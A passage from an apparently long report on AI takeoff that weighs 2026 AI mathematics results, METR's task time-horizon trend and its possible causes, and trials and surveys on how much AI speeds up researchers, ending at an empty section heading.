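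- In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports.
- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that it is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
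- In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined.
- November brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. OpenAI also proved how fast the time needed to multiply large matrices must grow with their size, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.
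- In early December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) and *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describe the two results.

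The first of these results came only ten months after the gold medal, and the Riemann hypothesis followed about six months later. At least on some problems, AI went from the level of an excellent student to beyond every living mathematician in less than a year and a half. That is much faster than chess or the full crossing in Go, but slightly slower than the few months that the fast view allows for takeoff as a whole.

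Nobody can yet say whether the pace is increasing. Mathematics has no Elo rating, and the number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. A list of successes also doesn't show how often AI failed, and the companies may have used far more computing power on the later problems. The successes also don't follow a clear order of difficulty. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), two Chinese companies announced perfect Olympiad scores in July 2026, two months after AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture.

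The results also do not show that AI is better than people at mathematics as a whole. In each case, people had already chosen the question and stated it precisely. Four of the results are counterexamples, which can depend on finding one cleverly chosen object, although the others are proofs of general statements. Some also build on a great deal of human work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier research it rests on. It is much harder to measure how well AI chooses problems or develops new theories.

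### From games and proofs to AI research

In all these fields, capability kept rising after it passed the human level, so there is little reason to expect capability in AI research to stop there. The cases are much weaker evidence about how fast it would rise.

The main difference is that none of these systems ran the research that produced it. A stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs. AlphaZero improved the games it learned from, but people designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout. Proving a theorem does not usually produce a better model either. The matrix multiplication result comes closest to an exception, because training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. But the result concerns how the amount of computation grows as matrices become extremely large, and it may bring no gain at the sizes AI companies use.

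Chess, Go and mathematics also provide clear, quick and inexpensive feedback. A game has a winner, and a computer can check a formal proof. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, while testing a new AI design at full scale is slow and expensive. Parts of AI research with a quick score, such as making code faster, could advance much as AlphaGo Zero did through self-play. Yudkowsky answers that people also had the rules of Go and a clear winner, yet needed centuries to learn what the program learned in days. That is a fair point about how fast machines can learn, but large experiments would still take just as long to run.

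Finally, success in one field is weak evidence about general ability. Machines overtook the best humans at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017, and began settling famous mathematical problems in 2026. If other fields follow at similarly scattered dates, general ability will pass the human level gradually, even if each field changes abruptly. According to the fast view, many fields will pass the human level at nearly the same time because they depend on a common skill. AlphaZero could not test this even across board games, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

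## The shortening doubling time of AI task length

The nearest equivalent of a chess rating for AI research is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they overlap with the work of an AI company. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. A feedback loop would produce this acceleration, but so would several other things.

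### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method with four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging from one second of human work to more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate.
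3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the length of the task, and reads the horizon off the curve.

A technical note from METR (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ),

where *t* is the length of the task. METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each AI to fit its results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, and it equals *h* × (¼)¹ᐟᵝ. If *β* is 0.6, that is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026 and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

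The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and AI usually finishes the same task several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

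### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January after adding 73 tasks and removing 15. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's latest estimate on 20 November.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
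| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026, revised tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, original tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| January 2026, revised tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour on the old tasks in March 2025.

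Most of the shortening took place before 2026. The November figure is longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for the period since 2024. Because the tasks changed, the longer figure does not prove that progress slowed, but it is not evidence that the doubling time kept shrinking either.

Horizons from different sets of tasks are even harder to compare. A rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of more than half a year. That conflicts with METR's estimate of the pace, probably because the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length.

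### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Companies train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress before and after this change on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. For these, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved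 two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on. But the WeirdML data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

The timing counts against the idea that a feedback loop started the speed-up. In 2024 AI could do little AI research. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes. Even in early 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. A feedback loop should also build up gradually as AI's help grows, rather than start with a jump when a new type of model arrives. If AI had been speeding up research, models without reasoning should have improved faster too.

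*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds some evidence on this last point by measuring how long a question can take a human before models answering without written reasoning fail half the time. That horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Answering without written reasoning therefore seems to have improved at a steady pace while the growth of METR's horizon sped up. This does not rule out some help from AI, because companies may have put their effort elsewhere.

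If reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, progress should eventually slow. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computing power for ordinary training and one for reinforcement learning. Raising the amount for reinforcement learning tenfold increases the total only from 100 to 109. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 199, but a third brings it to 1,099. The early increases need little extra computing power, but after that the company has to wait for more chips. *METR Time Horizons* predicts on these grounds that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no return to the old pace, but the period covered by the prediction doesn't end for another year.

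Scaling up reinforcement learning also did not bring the leap that some people had thought possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, and judged progress to be around 50% faster than the historical rate.

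### More computing power

Growth in computing power could explain the shorter doubling time without any new method, but only if that growth sped up after 2024 or companies started to use computing power differently, because steady growth in the number of chips would produce a steady trend. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, companies expanded both reinforcement learning and the computing power that models use while answering. The time-horizon data therefore don't show how much each change contributed.

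The size of a training run alone does not seem to be enough to produce a very large jump. Greenblatt points out that several runs much larger than GPT-4's had taken place by August 2025 without one. If computing power is nevertheless the main cause, the pace of progress should follow spending on chips and slow when investment slows, even if AI has become very good at research.

### New tasks and an uneven scale

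Part of the shortening comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR revised them in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5. The horizon therefore grew 26-fold between the two models on the old tasks and 61-fold on the revised ones. This shortened the estimated doubling time for the 29 months between the models from 6.2 months to 4.9.

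The change in tasks cannot account for all of the shortening. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024. If changes to the tasks were the main cause, the doubling time should move up or down with each revision instead of continuing to shrink.

Even with fixed tasks, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI progress is accelerating without a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and that no existing measure has one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing a task's difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with its length. They found that difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose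 fairly regularly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI models crossed this easy stretch at about the time the trend steepened. In the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from six minutes to about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. But the pace stayed high afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320. It doubled every 3.7 months, in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found no such distortion.

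### A number that must reach infinity

Growth in the time horizon may also be bound to accelerate. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original work, explains the argument in a research note for METR (2026). An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%, however long the task. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doubling time has to shrink at some point.

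A simple model shows that the doubling time can shorten even when an AI improves at a constant rate. In the model, the AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. If that chance is 10%, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 6.6 hours. At 5% the horizon is 13.5 hours, and at 1% it is 69 hours. If the chance starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point every month, the first doubling of the horizon takes about five months, the second takes two and a half, and the third takes a little over one.

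The definition of an AI's time horizon can make its growth very abrupt. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares an AI's success rate at each task length with that of METR's human testers rather than with a fixed 50%. By that definition, Claude's horizon reached about 840,000 years. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes.

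It is unclear whether growth has already become faster than exponential for this reason. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of trajectory to the results, including steady and accelerating ones, and finds that all four fit equally well. Epoch AI found clear acceleration but could not identify the shape of the curve either. According to Kwa, changing the assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move one model's forecast for the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

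### AI's own contribution

AI may have started to contribute after the acceleration was under way. The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's pace of progress has doubled, and Lifland and colleagues quote METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

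The public trend cannot confirm this. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 also roughly doubles the pace, but the length of tasks AI can complete was already growing about that fast in 2025, and reasoning models seem enough to explain that. The boost from reinforcement learning may have begun to fade while AI's help grew, leaving the overall pace about the same, but the trend would look the same if AI had contributed nothing and reinforcement learning still had room to expand.

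The explanations do lead to different expectations.

| Main cause | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The pace falls once this training uses a large share of computing power |
| Faster growth in computing power | The pace follows spending on chips |
| Changes to the tasks | The doubling time moves in either direction when METR revises the tasks |
| A horizon approaching infinity | Doubling times shrink on this measure but not necessarily on others |
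| AI speeding up research | The pace keeps rising even if chips and staff grow steadily |

Another halving of the doubling time would be consistent with either a feedback loop or a time horizon that is approaching infinity. The feedback loop would have better support if progress also accelerated on other measures during a period with no major change in training methods or in the growth of computing power.

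### Few long tasks and wide margins

In the January 2026 set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. A few results can therefore change an estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

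Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. METR recalculated one model's horizon as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the improved results made the fitted curve steeper.

METR reports wide margins of error. It estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Horizons at higher success rates are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

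The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

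Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious because they could distort the acceleration seen in 2025, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Suppose the long tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, and the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 160 minutes. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then be 6.4 months, close to the historical rate, instead of 3.7 months. The same error would hardly affect the trend since 2019, because that trend contains about a dozen doublings. The long-run growth of the horizon is therefore much better established than its recent acceleration.

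### Tasks with checkable answers

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Horizons on software tasks cannot support that conclusion, because horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

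Automatic scoring can overstate AI progress even within software. Any task that a program can score can also be used to train models by reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, both of which companies train models to do. Progress on METR's tasks may therefore be faster than progress on work that is harder to check. METR has found that AI's performance drops substantially when graders judge a result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

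METR's November report included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that AI is improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that it usually matches or beats METR's skilled testers at coding and optimisation. The remaining weakness in judgement matters because the feedback loop depends on research taste.

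Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the graph greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on their internal use of AI. For September 2026, his extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours. The internal figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times longer. When he compares the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

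A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the choice of an 80% success rate may exaggerate it. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as missing information, the 80% horizon is close to zero however capable the AI is. Naam's claim about growth bears more directly on the doubling time. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Four months is short, but a longer record of this kind would be a good check on whether the trend extends beyond benchmarks.

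### From longer tasks to takeoff

For self-contained work with checkable answers, the trend supports a rough forecast. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months. At the old pace, it would take about a year and a half.

Converting a horizon into a speed of research is much harder. Kwa notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because AI working on longer tasks will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. The conversion would require detailed records of how long people spend instructing AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

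The trend also does not show what will happen after AI fully automates research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will automate research from whether progress will then accelerate by itself. He considers faster progress strong evidence for an earlier date but only moderate evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. He argues that it is some evidence for such acceleration whatever its cause, because either AI has added a lot of research labour or each unit of research effort has produced more progress than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should therefore raise their estimate of the returns to research. That inference is weaker if the extra progress came from a single advance, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, because automated researchers might not find another one as good.

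The fast and gradual views both allow rapid progress before full research automation, so the trend barely changes the odds between them. A longer record would not solve this problem, because the measure stops working at about the point where takeoff begins. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so it cannot rate tasks that no human can complete. An AI that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a far more capable AI could not score higher.

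## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

METR's time horizons describe tasks that AI does alone. As long as people run AI research, the strength of the feedback loop also depends on how much faster they work with AI's help. Estimates of that effect range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because AI has improved and partly because the studies measured different things.

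### What labour uplift means

Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Suppose a company could either keep its AI tools or give them up and have all its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, three times as fast. If its managers would be equally happy with either, the labour uplift is 3. Tripling the number of employees would be worth less, because extra people have to coordinate and cannot shorten work that must be done in sequence.

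Nobody can observe labour uplift directly, so people often quote figures that are easier to collect, such as the share of code that AI writes. Suppose a programmer used to spend half the day coding, and AI now writes all of that code instantly. AI's share of the code is 100%, but the other work still takes half a day, so the programmer is only twice as fast.

Time saved is also misleading because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer keeps the same split, the day's output rises from four of each to four documents and eight code changes.

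- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5.
- The uplift in value lies in between. It is 1.41 if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes.

The gap between the three figures widens as AI gets better. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 1.67 for the old work, 3 for the new work and 2.24 for value. Labour uplift is closest to the figure for value, but people who estimate how long last week's work would have taken without AI will give the figure for the new work.

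METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible example. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

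Large savings on single tasks can also produce a much smaller gain overall. Tamkin and McCrory estimate that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%. They put the total productivity gain at around 17%, because those kinds of task make up only about 11% of work, weighted by wages. METR suspects that even this is too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it is best at.

### METR's 2025 trial

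A randomised trial can measure time savings without relying on people's guesses. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one that METR ran with 16 open-source software developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then determined whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, and reported the time they spent. Because they chose the tasks before the coin toss, access to AI could not inflate the result by changing which tasks they did.

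Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues looked for the causes in interviews and screen recordings. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and the AI often lacked background knowledge that the developers had never written down.

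The slowdown result is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that results could differ for newer models, smaller projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' beliefs about their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, which is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

### Why the follow-up was hard to run

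METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers who expected AI to help a lot tended to stay out of the trial or leave out the tasks where they expected it to help most.

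Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A few missing tasks of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so the developer is 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves the last task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

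*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by TFD (2026), gives a hint of this in the tasks that developers did submit. AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One participant did not complete any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task took.

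These selection problems get worse as AI improves, because developers give up more by doing half their work without it. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all of their work or none of it. The second design would stop developers from picking tasks, but would probably deter even more of the keenest AI users.

### More code than finished software

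Records of programmers' work avoid this problem because nobody has to stop using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

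The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then AI was writing about 90% of them. Someone judging by that share alone might have guessed that each developer's output had risen tenfold.

Some of the doubling may have had other causes. He and colleagues attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI when they compared developers with coworkers in the same month. Two other methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, although they think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the code and 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old, large projects.

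The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewing became the bottleneck. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that is a coarse test of quality, and He and colleagues did not measure how valuable the additional code was.

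*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work through to finished software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

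| Output per developer | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at each stage because people still have to do part of the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In the standard formula with equal weights, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would then raise the next stage's output by only 26%. This elasticity is different from the one between research labour and computing power.

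Releases of new apps increased in most of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

The last of these losses matters less to AI researchers because they do not depend on customers discovering their results. But choosing experiments can slow them down, just as reviewing slows down programmers. A count of releases could also miss gains if each release contains more than before.

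### What technical workers and Anthropic report

Researchers can survey people directly about the value of their work, though the answers may be wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April. In response to three differently worded questions, they reported median gains in the value of their work from AI of 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times, as one would expect if people were doing more tasks of lower value.

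On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with METR's first trial, which found a slowdown that spring, though the developers in that trial did a particular kind of work. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also checked the public work of two people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more, and was confident that both had overstated them.

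Epoch AI used three AI models, rather than workers, to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Among Codex's 41 core contributors, the share of working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates rose from 2% in spring 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

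Anthropic reports the largest gains. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The estimate therefore leaves out projects people took on only because AI made them easy enough, but it can still include unnecessary extras within a project. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat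 lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Greenblatt's objections

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the fourfold figure measures labour uplift. His best guess for the uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone, though he had little confidence in either number. He also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

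He mainly objects that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll or how long people spent on their answers. "Four times as productive" might mean that employees would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, or that the company would need four times as many people. Both are weaker claims than a labour uplift of 4.

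Greenblatt also found the figure hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that uplift would have to be about ten times greater before AI doubled its overall pace of progress. That implies a labour uplift of about 40-fold. Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough, even allowing for the fact that research also depends on computing power. Either Anthropic had a very different model of how research works, or its poll was measuring something looser than labour uplift.

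The difference matters for forecasts. If Greenblatt became convinced that the true labour uplift was 4, he would expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four, mainly because that uplift would imply that AI is already much more capable than he had thought. He suggested that Anthropic, or preferably an outside group, question employees who understand the different definitions. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of other people's work more realistically than that of their own.

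### From eight times the code to labour uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate labour uplift from Anthropic's code output instead of opinions. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did not help with anything else. In the Cobb–Douglas form, the uplift is the factor by which code output increased, raised to the power of the share of time once spent coding. An eightfold increase therefore gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

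Kwa found that, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly, how much AI speeds them up hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
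| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When the elasticity is low, researchers have little use for extra code and move their time to other work. They would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, in which case the time they save would be worth a lot. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code.

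The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. The Cobb–Douglas uplift falls to 1.9 if that share was 30% instead of 50%, and rises to 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked.

The calculation also treats a new line of code as worth as much as an old one. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, and correcting for this as well lowers the estimated uplift to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code of little use because it has become easy and fun. But any help AI gives with other work would raise the estimate.

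Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The GitHub data are a reason for caution. Developers' lines of code increased 17-fold, which his basic formula would convert into an uplift of more than 4, but they published only 30% more releases.

Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates are closer than they look. Kwa reads Anthropic's chart as showing that engineers merged 5.8 times as much code in the first quarter of 2026 as they had before. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.55 if all that code was worth 2.4 times the old amount. They disagree mostly about the value of the additional code, which Anthropic could study but outsiders cannot.

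### Research without people

All of these figures measure how much AI helps people. Once research is automated, the strength of the loop depends on how well AI does the work that people still do now, and labour uplift is weak evidence of that.

Suppose coding took up half of a ten-day research project and AI now does it almost instantly, so research goes twice as fast, an uplift of 2. If AI later learns to do the other half 20 times as fast as a person, the project takes a quarter of a day, and research goes 40 times as fast as without AI. If AI can do the other half only at human speed, each project still takes five days, and any further gain must come from running many projects at once. An uplift of 2 is consistent with both outcomes, and slow experiments or a shortage of chips could limit research speed in either case.

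A high uplift would not settle the question either, because the work left to people would still limit the pace of research. A model can also help researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a successor to the model in its poll, was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

How quickly the remaining human steps disappear may be a better clue to what happens next. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers overtook human ones within months of the mandate, once people could no longer keep up. If AI took over the choice of research directions as quickly, a modest uplift could turn into full research automation with little warning, as the fast view requires. But reviewers check code that already exists, and the company could still rely on people when the AI reviewers missed something. A company that let AI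 choose its experiments might not learn for months whether the choices were bad.

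## What has been observed inside AI companies

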